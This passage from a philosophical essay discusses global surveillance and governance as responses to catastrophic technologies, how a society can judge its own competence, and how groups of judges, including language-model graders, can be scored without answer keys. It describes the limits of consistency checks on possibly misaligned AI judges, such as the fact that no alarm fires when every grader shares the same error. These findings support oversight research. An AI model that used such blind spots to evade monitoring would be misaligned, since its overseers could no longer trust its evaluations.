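Bostrom considers other remedies before turning to policing and world government. He thinks halting all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, though people could sensibly avoid or slow particular lines of research. Changing people's motives would do little about weapons of mass destruction that are easy to make. One person might be able to end civilisation with such a weapon, or it might take thousands. Halving the number of people willing to do so would help only if the number needed fell between the old total and the new one. Bostrom estimates that such a halving would reduce the risk by perhaps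 5 or 10 per cent.

To show how far policing could go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers investigate what it finds. At about 140 dollars a person each year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom's remedies, warned that people often misread him as simply recommending mass surveillance. Bostrom claims only that if a single malicious use of some biological technology could kill billions, every state would need this kind of control or something equally reliable. He says the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and global governance, but does not judge whether that reason outweighs the objections.

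He does think waiting for a clear warning would be risky. The Cold War superpowers lived for decades under an obvious threat of nuclear annihilation and still gave up only some of their weapons. A biological recipe might leave only hours or days to respond, but a surveillance system would take years to build.

In a Type-0 disaster, a whole civilisation is wrong about its own competence. Bostrom defines it as one in which the people involved would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated perfectly. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. A world authority that trusted the same calculation would have approved the test. Unlike a single cautious laboratory, it could make everybody wait while scientists checked, but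 it would first need a reason to doubt the calculation.

### Tribes, knights and states

Andrew Bard Schmookler (1984), in *The Parable of the Tribes*, explains why states find it so hard to restrain themselves collectively. He imagines several tribes within reach of one another, all of which choose peace except one that wants to conquer its neighbours. The aggressor may exterminate one tribe and absorb another. A third may flee, leaving its land to the aggressor. A fourth may defend itself successfully, but only by copying the aggressor's weapons and organisation. In all four cases the aggressor's way of life spreads. Schmookler concludes that a single aggressor can make all the others seek power, so no tribe can choose peace by itself.

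Schmookler thinks this process has shaped civilisation since the beginning of agriculture, which allowed societies to grow until they met. Societies that were good at gathering power survived, and many kinder ways of living disappeared, although nobody chose this result. He blames the circumstances rather than human nature. Even a wise government that feared mirror life might make it in secret if it suspected a rival of doing so.

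Hanson worries that cultures no longer compete enough to eliminate bad customs, while Schmookler argues that competition eliminated many good ones. Both may be right, since a contest for power tests how well a society can fight but reveals little about whether it should have a particular weapon. Schmookler also admits that weak societies can survive for centuries beside strong ones, so societies may have time to make an agreement before selection is complete.

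In *The Civilizing Process* (1939), the German-born sociologist Norbert Elias described how such a contest ended inside European countries. Frank Elwell summarises the argument in *Norbert Elias*. Medieval knights lived on their own estates and fought their neighbours. As trade grew, kings could tax it to pay for armies, and firearms gave massed infantry an advantage over nobles on horseback. Lords eliminated one another until one ruler in each territory had a monopoly on force and taxation. The surviving nobles became courtiers, who had to control their tempers because their success depended on pleasing the king. Over the following centuries, families taught similar restraint to their children, who came to feel ashamed of behaviour that earlier generations had avoided only out of fear, if at all.

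If Elias is right, self-restraint begins as obedience to somebody else. The knights he described became restrained because they had lost, not because they had become wise enough to limit themselves, as Castoriadis wanted citizens to do. Andrew Linklater, in *Social Standards of Self-Restraint in World Politics*, reports that Elias saw no monopoly on force above states and expected their restraint to remain fragile. Elias thought that being willing to burn whole cities with nuclear weapons was not fundamentally different from using poisoned arrows in early warfare. He was still lecturing on nuclear weapons in 1985, according to E-International Relations' *Norbert Elias, Process Sociology and International Relations*.

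*The Theory of the Civilizing Process* lists critics' objections to the theory itself, including that Elias treats history as if it had a goal, generalises from Europe and gets European history wrong. Linklater's objection is more useful here. He thinks Elias overlooked the restraint that great powers developed without an authority above them. After the Napoleonic Wars they began to consult one another about crises, and since 1945 they have avoided fighting one another directly. Other followers of Elias have argued that nuclear weapons encouraged this by making both sides cautious.

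This is evidence that states can limit themselves with nobody above them, but its strength is hard to judge. Bostrom cites an estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, while the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the danger was always low. Linklater thought it had become absurd to suppose that industrial states could settle major differences by force, but Russia tried to do so in Ukraine in 2022. Most importantly, fear of retaliation restrains a state from attacking a rival that can hit back, but not from running an experiment it wrongly believes is safe.

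Elias expected states to keep competing, by violent or peaceful trials of strength, until larger monopolies of force absorbed them. Schmookler's parable gives a reason to distrust a world authority that arose in this way. It would be whichever society had been best at acquiring power, which is no evidence that it would be good at deciding how much power people can safely have. States could instead create an authority by agreement, as the American states did, but Bostrom's timing argument suggests that they might agree too late.

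### Who would judge the authority

A national court can already overrule a parliament, and an international court of human rights can find that a national law breaks a treaty. Some people would let international courts strike such laws down, though those courts' judges do not answer to the nation concerned. Kis describes this as the old problem of judicial review "raised to a higher level". A world authority could supervise the international court, but nobody would supervise the world authority, and its members would be fallible people from the same civilisation that could not trust its own judgement.

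Hobbes used this regress to argue against putting any judge above a sovereign. Whoever could punish the sovereign would become a new sovereign, he wrote, and would need "a third, to punish the second; and so continually without end". He preferred to stop at the first sovereign and accept that nobody would judge him. Legal systems do something similar when they give one court the last word. Robert Jackson, a justice of the United States Supreme Court, wrote in 1953 that its judges were infallible only because they were final.

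A final judge can be useful even when it is wrong. Two states that each fear a surprise attack may be safer under almost any firm ruling than under none, so an authority that nobody judges could deal with many of Bostrom's Type-2a cases. It does much worse when the danger is a mistake about the facts, because its decision ends the argument that might have exposed the mistake, and nobody has the right to stop an experiment it has approved.

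The regress assumes that a judge must stand above whoever he judges. Madison's branches avoid the regress by judging one another. A president can veto a law, a legislature can remove a president, and a court can overrule them both, although it depends on them for its members and its money. Athens had done much the same with its Assembly and its juries. Bostrom suggests a modern version for surveillance, in which several independent parties would have to approve the system's operation and each official would see only the information he needed.

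A circle fails if its members collude, and it can't catch an error they all share. It is also slow. Madison's system makes it easy to block action, which is a good default when someone proposes a dangerous experiment. But if a dangerous experiment has to be stopped within a few hours, one member's refusal to give permission could be fatal. The designers could let any member order a halt and require all of them to agree before lifting it, but then one malicious member could halt anything.

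Elias gives some reason to hope that a circle would form by itself. He thought that a ruler with a monopoly needs more and more people to run it, and comes to depend on them almost as much as they depend on him. They then demand a share of its benefits. In his view this helped turn absolute monarchies into democracies, though it took centuries. There is less reason to hope for this under a world authority of the kind Bostrom describes, because software would do much of the watching, so the rulers might need fewer people.

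Another option is to limit the authority's powers without having anyone judge how it uses them. Bostrom's argument supports only limited powers. The police would need to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, such as destroying a city, and the world body would need to settle only those disputes that could devastate civilisation. It would have no authority over taxes, religion or most of what governments do.

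Someone would still have to decide which cases fall within these limits, and Waldron's objection about the crew applies again. A government that wanted to silence a critic could say that his work endangered civilisation. A limit on the authority's equipment is harder to evade than a limit on its purposes. Bostrom mentions that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. An inspector who could see only those orders could miss a great deal, but he would have no means of reading everyone's letters.

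### When the authority is the disaster

Madison feared that an independent king might turn against everybody. A world authority could do the same, and people would have nowhere to flee. Bostrom acknowledges that it would create a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or a small group captured it, the regime might never permit the experiments that could show people a better way to live. He also accepts that building surveillance for use only in an emergency would create a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" that anyone who gained control of it could use.

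His main reply is that refusing to build such a system would not remove the danger. After the first few cities were destroyed, frightened people would probably demand one anyway, and a government would build it in a hurry with fewer safeguards. A careful project in quieter times might therefore reduce the chance of tyranny. This is plausible if the disaster is coming, but if the urn contains no black ball, people would have accepted the risk of tyranny for protection they never needed.

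Schmookler also defended central government in *Debate in the Earth First! Journal about 'The Parable of the Tribes'* (1985–1987), where he accused anarchist critics of equating centralisation with tyranny. The two are different, since many strong national governments are not tyrannies. But people can compare a national government with its neighbours, emigrate from it, or see it lose a war, and they could do none of these under a world government.

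Bostrom's definition of devastation makes the choice harder because it includes catastrophes from which humanity could recover. The death of 15 per cent of humanity would be a greater loss of life than any disaster in recorded history, but most people would survive and could change their institutions afterwards. A captured world authority might leave everyone alive but prevent them from changing anything. But people who survived an attack with an easily made weapon would still know how to make it, so the attacks might continue until nobody could recover. The case for a world authority is therefore strongest against dangers that would kill everyone or keep recurring, and much weaker against a single catastrophe that most people would survive.

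Bostrom suggests that anyone trying to protect civilisation might begin with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and better tracking of dangerous materials. He warns that these measures would cover only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only temporarily. But if the officials tracking these materials were corrupt or mistaken, other people could still find out and dismiss them.

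## Whether a collective can consistently believe it is incompetent

Wei Dai's list of human flaws applies to him too. If people are as bad at philosophy as he thinks, they may also be bad at judging how good they are at it, and his list could be one of their mistakes. Anyone who wants a society to hold back because its judgement is poor has the same difficulty. The society has to use that judgement to conclude that it is poor, and the worse the judgement is, the less reliable the conclusion. *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, an encyclopedia entry on the problem, notes that doubting someone else's competence to judge is not illogical, but that people who doubt their own seem to risk contradicting themselves.

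The puzzle cannot show that a society's judgement is fine. Suppose a society sincerely concludes that its judgement is poor. Either it is right, or it has made a serious mistake about itself. In both cases something is wrong with its judgement, though the society doesn't yet know how much is wrong or what to do about it.

### Unreliable judges and anti-experts

In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, the philosophers Andy Egan and Adam Elga (2005) distinguish unreliable faculties from anti-reliable ones. An unreliable faculty tracks the truth poorly, like a compass whose needle points anywhere, while an anti-reliable one tends to be wrong, like a compass that points south. An anti-expert is anti-reliable about a subject, meaning that her confident beliefs about it tend to be false.

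In Egan and Elga's example, a geologist, Professor X, examines Professor Z's record and finds that Z's beliefs about geology are highly inaccurate. X can reasonably call Z an anti-expert. Then X learns that she is Z. Her bad record is evidence that her present views are mistaken too, so she should change them until she is no longer an anti-expert.

A society cannot consistently be confident in a judgement and also believe that the judgement is probably wrong. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that a new technology is safe. That judgement is wrong only if the technology is unsafe, so the society can put the chance of being wrong at no more than 5 per cent. If it put that chance at 70 per cent, its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe" would add up to at least 165 per cent, when they must add up to 100.

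The limit is slightly looser for a whole subject. If the society is 95 per cent sure of each of ten claims about the technology, it should expect half a claim to be false on average. It can then be at most 10 per cent sure that five or more are false, because a higher probability would by itself push the expected number above a half. Egan and Elga prove similar bounds on how far people can reasonably believe they are mistaken about a subject.

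A society cannot consistently be 95 per cent sure that a technology is safe and also consider itself an anti-expert on the matter, meaning that its confident judgements tend to be wrong. It has to drop the belief. Switching to the belief that the technology is dangerous may not help if the fault lies in how the society judges, because its record of being confidently wrong would then be a reason to think the technology safe. It can avoid the inconsistency only by not being confident either way.

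A society can consistently consider itself merely unreliable. It can believe that its verdicts on new technologies are hardly better than guesses, and therefore hold that belief with only about as much confidence as it would a guess. Dai's complaint is consistent if he means that people are unreliable at philosophy, but if he meant that their confident philosophical conclusions are usually false, he could not consistently be confident of his own.

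### How a committee can disbelieve itself

The arithmetic applies only if the society has one coherent set of beliefs and knows what they are, and many societies do not. A national academy can consistently call a ministry an anti-expert, just as Professor X could before she knew who Professor Z was. The contradiction appears only when a government accepts the academy's report and keeps the ministry's policy.

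A group can contradict itself even when every member is consistent. Suppose a committee of five votes on whether each of three technologies is safe. Two members think all three are safe. The other three each think only one is safe, and each picks a different one. Every technology therefore gets three votes out of five, and the committee declares them all safe. But three of the five members would also vote that most of the committee's verdicts are wrong, because each of them disagrees with two of the three. By majority vote, the committee then believes both that all three technologies are safe and that most of its verdicts are wrong. The example adapts a paradox about voting that Anscombe published in 1976.

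A group that only counts votes can therefore believe that it is an anti-expert, but it can't act on both that belief and its verdicts. It would have to reconsider some of its verdicts, and the vote doesn't show which ones.

Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that it can be rational to think oneself an anti-expert, and describes cases in which the belief makes real people more rational. This is plausible for people who cannot change their minds at will. Officials who always underestimate the cost of railways may still find each new estimate convincing, but they do better if they know they underestimate and have a rule that adds half to every estimate. They then act as though they had stopped believing their estimates, which for practical purposes is most of what Egan and Elga ask.

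### Correcting confidence by the record

A society that dropped every belief it had reason to doubt would throw away whatever it does know. Sherrilyn Roush, an American philosopher, proposed a more economical remedy in *Second Guessing* (2009). She called it recalibration: people change their confidence to match how often they have been right at that level of confidence. In symbols, the rule is

P_new(q) = P_old(q | P_old(q) = x and PR(q | P_old(q) = x) = y) = y

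Here q is a claim, P_old(q) is the society's original confidence in it, and PR is an objective probability, which the society estimates from its record. In words, if the claims a society holds with confidence x come true in a proportion y of cases, its new confidence in each of those claims should be y.

Suppose that when the society in the example has been 95 per cent sure of something, it has been right only 60 per cent of the time. Its confidence that the technology is safe should then fall to 60 per cent. This raises its estimate of the chance of danger from 5 to 40 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new about the technology. The same rule would make a timid society more confident if the claims it held at 60 per cent came true more often than that.

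Recalibration avoids the puzzle because the society can correct its own judgement instead of having to accept it as it stands or discard it. It adjusts its confidence the way a person subtracts three kilos from the reading on a bathroom scale that always shows three kilos too many. This works only if the society's confidence varies with the truth. If claims held with 95 per cent confidence and claims held with 30 per cent confidence both came true 60 per cent of the time, that confidence would carry no information about which claims were true.

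The correction need not go on forever. The society now holds the claim at 60 per cent and could check how often it has been right at 60 per cent, but that record describes its uncorrected judgements. It has a reason to correct itself again only if its corrected judgements also turn out to be miscalibrated.

The record cannot come from the same judgement it is used to correct. If the people who said that earlier technologies were safe also decide, by the same reasoning, whether those technologies proved safe, they will conclude that they were right. Somebody has to write the claims down with their probabilities before the outcome is known, keep all of them, and score them against what happened. The claims must also concern the same kind of question that is now being judged, because a society that is excellent at predicting whether bridges will stand may be hopeless at predicting how a new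 organism will spread.

Even a short record can show that a society is overconfident. If the society has checked only 20 claims that it held at 95 per cent, and 12 were true, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for its real success rate runs from about 36 to 81 per cent. That range is too wide to show how overconfident the society is, but all of it lies well below 95. For a danger like mirror life there are no past cases, so the society would have to rely on its record with smaller mistakes and hope that they are similar enough.

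### Why a trusted method recommends itself

The decision to go by the record is also a judgement that someone may doubt. David Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), discussed how to choose an inductive method, a systematic way of letting evidence govern how strongly one believes things. To choose the most accurate method, one has to estimate how accurate each is, and that already takes a method. Lewis compared this to consumer magazines that rank one another, since a reader looking for the best magazine must first decide whose ranking to believe.

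Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. He argued that nobody can steadily trust any other kind. If someone trusts a method that estimates a rival to be more accurate, she should switch to the rival, and keep switching until she reaches an immodest method.

Immodesty alone is a poor qualification. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looked into her crystal ball to check whether it was reliable and saw the answer "Yes".

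His main result is more troubling. It concerns a family of methods, studied by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, that differ only in how cautiously they learn from experience. To estimate the chance that the next case will be of a certain kind, each method adds λ imaginary cases to the real ones, divided equally among the k possible kinds. If s is the number of real cases and sᵢ the number of the kind in question, the estimate is (sᵢ + λ/k)/(s + λ). Suppose a society has adopted ten new technologies and none has caused a disaster. With two kinds, safe and disastrous, and λ = 2, the estimated chance that the next will be safe is 11/12, or about 92 per cent. With λ = 0 it is 100 per cent.

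Lewis proved that, on the measure of accuracy he had taken from Carnap, for any given evidence exactly one of these methods is immodest. When all the observed cases are alike, that method is the one with λ = 0. A society that picked its method this way would be certain, after even one safe technology, that the next was safe. Lewis thought this certainty plainly unreasonable and preferred to give up the measure of accuracy. Later critics changed the measure and found that every method in the family passes the test on any evidence. So the test may pick out the most reckless method or exclude none of them, depending on the measure.

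### What has to be exempt from doubt

Elga's *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010) applies Lewis's idea to people who take disagreement seriously. On what he calls a conciliatory view, anyone who learns that a respected adviser disagrees should move at least a little towards the adviser's opinion, whatever the subject. This looks like a good rule for a society that doubts itself. The rule doesn't require the society to give in to whoever is most stubborn, because an adviser who was always going to repeat himself adds no new information when he does.

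But people also disagree about how to respond to disagreement. Brian Weatherson points out that some of his equally talented and informed friends think a person should give such a friend's view the same weight as their own, while others disagree. Anyone who follows this rule must give weight to the views of people who reject it, and so must become less confident in the rule.

Elga argues that a fundamental method cannot coherently require its user to switch to a conflicting one. His example can be adapted to a reactor regulator. Under method M, she restarts a reactor after a near miss followed by a clean inspection. Under method N, she keeps it shut. Suppose M also requires her to switch to N after any near miss. After a near miss and a clean inspection, M then requires her both to restart the reactor and, by way of N, to keep it shut, which is impossible. The same conflict can arise if M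 only requires her to move part of the way towards N. Elga concludes that a fundamental method must be "dogmatic with respect to its own correctness". He recommends moving towards advisers' views on many matters, but not on how to respond to disagreement.

This means that a self-critical society has to exempt some part of its thinking from its own doubt, though that part may be quite small. Elga counts a method as fundamental only if no other method governs or evaluates it. A safety agency, a constitution, or a belief that a given technology is safe is not fundamental in this sense, because people can assess it by something else. The exempt part might be little more than a commitment to go by evidence and to lower one's confidence when the record is bad.

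Blessenohl (2015), in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, objects that nobody has given a consistent reason for exempting the rule from itself. The usual argument for revising one's view when others disagree is that disagreement is evidence of a mistake, and this applies equally to disagreement about how to handle disagreement. Elga has shown that a rule must exempt itself to be consistent, but he still needs the usual argument to explain why people should revise their views on everything else, and that argument rules out the exemption.

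The philosopher John Pittard tried to supply the missing reason, which Blessenohl explains through a disagreement between Alice and Bob. Alice believes in lowering her confidence in a view when others disagree with it, and Bob rejects this rule. If she lowers her confidence in the rule because Bob rejects it, she defers to his conclusion but relies on the rule he rejects. If she keeps her confidence, she ignores his conclusion but avoids relying on the rule. Neither response is more deferential, so her respect for Bob gives her no reason to change her mind. Blessenohl answers that the argument from evidence does not support treating the two kinds of deference as equal, and that Pittard's defence fails when Bob merely has some doubts about the rule.

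Blessenohl seems to be right that the exemption needs a better defence, but his objection is less serious for a society than for a theory of rational belief. The theory ought to explain why it stops where it does, whereas a society has to stop somewhere to decide anything. A society can also follow a rule without being certain that the rule is correct, as someone may keep a promise while unsure which theory of ethics is true. David Christensen, whose view Blessenohl mentions without discussing, accepts that two sound ideals of reasoning can conflict here. The dispute is still open. *More hope for conciliationism* defends the conciliatory view against one critic who wrote its "obituary" and another who saw "no hope" for it.

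In practice, people may stretch the exemption too far. A government could claim that its whole security doctrine was fundamental and therefore beyond question. Elga's argument doesn't support that claim, because other people can judge a security doctrine by whether it keeps people safe.

### When doubt is a reason to wait

A society's doubt about its own judgement favours restraint only when a mistaken delay is easier to undo than a mistaken action. The society uses the same judgement to decide whether to hold back, so if it has been overconfident that new technologies are safe, it may have been equally overconfident that delay is harmless.

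Suppose a society would suffer lasting harm H if it used an unsafe technology, and lasting harm S if it waited to use a safe one. If p is the society's confidence that the technology is safe, using it has an expected harm of (1 − p)H and waiting has an expected harm of pS, so waiting is better when H/S is greater than p/(1 − p). A society that is 95 per cent confident should therefore wait only if H is more than 19 times S, while one that is 60 per cent confident should wait if H is more than 1.5 times S.

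Recalibration therefore changes the decision only when the ratio lies between 1.5 and 19. Mirror life is far above that range, because people could lift a needless halt but could not recall the bacteria once released. Even a society that was 95 per cent sure mirror life was safe should wait. When an error is easy to reverse and delay does serious harm, even a society with a dismal record should go ahead and monitor the results.

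Gene drives are a harder case. A mosquito normally passes a given gene to about half its offspring, but a gene drive passes it to nearly all of them, so it can spread through a wild population even if it harms the insects that carry it. Biologists hope to use one to suppress the mosquitoes that transmit malaria. Such a drive might spread across borders, and nobody could be sure of recalling it. But malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children, and the deaths that occur during a delay are irreversible too.

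Suppose that a release would prevent half of these deaths, so that ten years of needless delay would lead to about three million deaths. A society that had recalibrated its confidence in the release's safety to 60 per cent should then wait only if it expected an unsafe release to do more harm than the loss of four and a half million lives. Losing one mosquito species from a region would probably do less harm than that, but a collapse of the region's food supplies could do much more. The society has a good count of the deaths but can only guess at the ecological effects. Besides recalibrating its confidence that a release is safe, it therefore needs to estimate how bad an unsafe one would be, and its record on that question may be no better than its record on safety.

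The calculation also assumes that by the end of the delay the society will know whether the drive is safe. It might learn this from ten years of field studies, but if the same officials spent those years rereading the same reports, as many people would die and the society would still be 60 per cent sure. A society with poor judgement might do better to make the action easier to undo, for instance by starting with a drive designed to die out after a few generations, than to spend the decade trying to become wiser.

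## What a group can and cannot learn about its competence from the inside

The members of a group can agree just as often when they are usually wrong as when they are usually right. Officials who spent ten years rereading the same reports might come to agree about whether a gene drive was safe. Most people would find their agreement reassuring, but it would not show that the officials were competent to judge.

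### Two panels that look the same

How often judges agree does not, by itself, show how often they are right. Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions independently, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. They are all right in 51.2 per cent of cases (0.8³) and all wrong in 0.8 per cent (0.2³), so they are unanimous in 52 per cent. Three independent judges who are each right only 20 per cent of the time are also unanimous in 52 per cent of cases, but nearly always on the wrong answer. A majority of the first panel is right in 89.6 per cent of cases, compared with 10.4 per cent for the second.

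The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If each is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 16 per cent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure. The theorem therefore gives a society good reason to trust its majorities only if it already knows that its members are more likely to be right than wrong.

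Even when a secret ballot stops real voters from copying one another, they also share mistakes, as reviewers who learned from the same textbook do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a tension between Condorcet's assumptions of independence and competence. Voters may be independent given the evidence they share, but when that evidence is misleading, most of them will be wrong.

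Suppose each voter has an 80 per cent chance of being right on nine questions in ten, and a 20 per cent chance on the tenth, where the evidence is misleading. Each voter is then right 74 per cent of the time overall, well above the 50 per cent threshold in Condorcet's jury theorem. Yet even a huge electorate would get only about 90 per cent of the questions right. The vote would split roughly 80 to 20 on every question, so nobody could tell from the count which majorities were wrong.

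### Grading judges without the answers

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate doctors' error rates when the true diagnoses are unknown. The method starts with a provisional set of diagnoses, such as the majority's, and scores each doctor against them. It then gives more weight to the doctors who scored well, works out new diagnoses, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

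On yes-or-no questions, any estimate of the judges' accuracy based only on their votes has a mirror image that fits those votes equally well. If we swap every "yes" and "no" in the answer key, a judge who was right 80 per cent of the time becomes one who was right 20 per cent of the time, even though the votes are the same. To choose between the two estimates, the statistician has to assume something extra, usually that most of the judges beat chance. A society therefore can't use this method to find out whether its experts beat chance.

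Having more than two possible answers can help a group judge its competence, because with three options good judges mostly choose the same one, while judges who tend to miss the right answer split between the other two. If wrong answers divide evenly, three judges who are right 80 per cent of the time all agree in 51.4 per cent of cases, but three who are right 20 per cent of the time all agree in only 13.6 per cent. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that with three or more options the votes can in principle reveal each judge's accuracy, even if every judge does worse than guessing. The proof assumes that the judges err independently and spread their errors evenly.

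In one test, nine small language models answered 1,560 questions. A simple majority vote was right 63.0 per cent of the time. A version of Dawid and Skene's method, which weighted the models by reliability estimated from their votes alone, raised this to 72.3 per cent. Weights based on known answers gave 73.0 per cent. So a group can sometimes learn from its own disagreements which members to trust.

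However, this success depended on where the calculation started. When Rozza and colleagues began by assuming that each model was right 60 per cent of the time, the final answers were right at least 71 per cent of the time. When they began with 30 per cent, the calculation rated the strongest models as very unreliable, and fewer than one answer in ten was right. This inverted ranking fitted the votes better. The problem almost disappeared when they used eight answers from each model instead of one. The method then identified the better models but still greatly overestimated the group's accuracy, with an average confidence of 99.1 per cent when its answers were right 76.9 per cent of the time.

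One likely reason is that the models shared errors. When two of them were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer at least ten percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and this was as true of models from different families as of models from the same family. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an even clearer case in a panel of nine AI judges, which was equivalent to only about two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1 per cent), when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

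Agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is right when errors are spread across many wrong answers. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested this by redrawing charts in eight styles without changing the data and asking AI models the same question about each version. They show that if no wrong answer attracts more than half of the errors, an answer given more than half of the time must be right. If all the errors fall on one wrong answer, no amount of agreement can guarantee correctness. But measuring how errors are spread requires some questions with known answers.

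They also trained a model on the answers it gave most often across the redrawn charts, and its accuracy fell in all five runs. People are not language models, but an institution that promotes people for agreeing could similarly lose the variety of opinion that once made its agreement informative.

### What disagreement proves

A group can learn more about its competence from disagreement than from agreement. As Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, two experts who give different answers to a factual question cannot both be right, but if they agree on everything, their scores could be anything from zero to perfect.

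On yes-or-no questions, the rate of disagreement sets limits on the average accuracy of two judges. Exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, and both are right or both wrong whenever they agree. If they disagree on a fraction *d* of the questions, their average accuracy *a* must satisfy

*d*/2 ≤ *a* ≤ 1 − *d*/2

Comparing the judgements of two institutions can reveal that at least one is incompetent, but it cannot show that either is competent. If an academy and a ministry disagree about 30 per cent of technologies, their average accuracy is somewhere between 15 and 85 per cent. A government that needed both to be right 90 per cent of the time would know that at least one had fallen short. If they never disagreed, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent.

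Corrada-Emmanuel draws too strong a conclusion from a worked example in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025). Two graders compare 25 pairs of answers and judge whether A is better, B is better or the two are tied. He concludes that, whatever the true answers were, at least one grader must have scored below 50 per cent in at least one of these three categories. But suppose the grader who chose B 18 times was right about all 25 pairs. On his published counts, the other grader would then have been right on three of the four A pairs, 10 of the 18 B pairs and all three ties, which is above 50 per cent in every category.

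The graders disagreed on nine pairs, so they made at least nine mistakes between them, and at least one of them made five or more. If the job required both to be right more than 80 per cent of the time, this would be enough to show that at least one had fallen short. Corrada-Emmanuel compares such checks to smoke alarms, which do not show what is burning or how to put it out. The checks also can't identify which grader is at fault, and they detect nothing when every grader makes the same mistake.

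A judge who gives the same verdict each time is not necessarily more reliable. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two AI judges scored the same responses three times. The one that gave identical scores 97.3 per cent of the time matched human ratings less closely than the one that did so 92.3 per cent of the time.

A group can also look for disagreement. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes a procedure for AI systems that answer medical questions. When all the candidate answers agree, the system searches for evidence against them, answers again after considering that evidence, and counts how many answers stay the same. Human committees do something similar when they appoint a devil's advocate. A belief that survives such a search deserves more trust than one nobody has challenged, though people who share a blind spot may overlook the evidence that would expose it.

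### When majorities contradict one another

A society that asked its institutions whether it was competent might not get a consistent answer. Suppose it counts as competent to handle a technology only if it can both foresee the technology's effects and stop it if something goes wrong. Three institutions vote on each point.

| Body | We can foresee the effects | We can stop it | We are competent |
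|---|---|---|---|
| Academy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ministry | Yes | No | No |
| Parliament | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each body's opinions are consistent, but majority voting accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit, who study group agency, call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that no voting rule can always avoid it if the rule accepts every consistent set of opinions, treats all members alike, and decides every proposition by the same method, using only the votes on that proposition.

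The society has to give up one of these conditions. It could vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion, and so declare itself competent. Or it could vote only on the conclusion and declare itself incompetent, but it could not give a reason that a majority accepts. Officials who want a particular result could get it by choosing which of the two to put to the vote.

The two procedures also make mistakes at different rates. Suppose each body is right about each premise 80 per cent of the time, independently. If the society is competent, voting on the premises gives the right result about 80 per cent of the time and voting on the conclusion about 70 per cent. If the society can foresee the effects but cannot stop the technology, voting on the premises wrongly declares it competent about 9 per cent of the time, and voting on the conclusion about 7 per cent. Voting on the conclusion is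 therefore more cautious, which is an advantage when false confidence could be fatal.

The dilemma can also serve as a warning, because it arises only when some of the bodies disagree, which means at least one of them is wrong. If all three had wrongly answered "yes" to everything, the record would have looked coherent.

### When the confident person is wrong

Votes leave out how sure people are, and sharing this can make a group more accurate. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* describes an experiment that Bahador Bahrami and colleagues published in 2010. Two people each watched two brief displays of six striped patches and said which display contained a patch with a slightly different contrast. If they disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. Pairs with similar eyesight did better together than the better partner did alone, even without being told whether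 their answers were right.

Bahrami and colleagues explained this with a model in which partners tell each other how confident they are. If the partners' sensitivities to the contrast are s₁ and s₂, the pair's sensitivity in the model is (s₁ + s₂)/√2. Two equally sensitive partners would therefore be about 41 per cent more sensitive together than alone. But if one partner is less than about 41 per cent as sensitive as the other, the pair does worse than its better member, because the weaker partner's confidence counts for too much.

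*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) showed that the gain does not require conversation. Koriat gave 38 people the same kind of task separately, grouped them into 19 pairs only for the analysis, and took the more confident person's answer each time. These answers were right 69.9 per cent of the time, against 67.8 per cent for the better member of each pair. Taking the answer of the most confident of three people raised accuracy to 71.9 per cent.

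He then looked at comparisons of lines and shapes, including many that most people get wrong. On the items most people got right, following the more confident person raised accuracy from the better member's 82.5 per cent to 85.9 per cent. On the items most people got wrong, it lowered accuracy from 26.6 to 19.9 per cent. Following the less confident person on those items would have given 31.9 per cent.

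Koriat argues that people are more confident in the answer most people would give, whether or not it is true, because they draw on much the same clues. Most people have heard more about Sydney than Canberra, so when asked which is the capital of Australia, those who choose Sydney tend to be surer than those who choose Canberra, even if they don't know what anyone else answered.

A society can't put its least confident experts in charge of every question, because they do worse on ordinary ones. Before relying on them, it would have to know which questions fool most people. Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist then at the University of Basel, asked in The Psychologist whether any cues could identify such questions in advance. Questions about new technologies may well be among them, since people judge these technologies by the same few familiar examples.

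Koriat's pairs never met, and real partners might sometimes talk each other out of a mistake. But Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller found that people who made judgements with a partner were more confident in them and took less advice from others, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*. This cancelled out any advantage the pairs had over individuals.

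### Letting the facts decide

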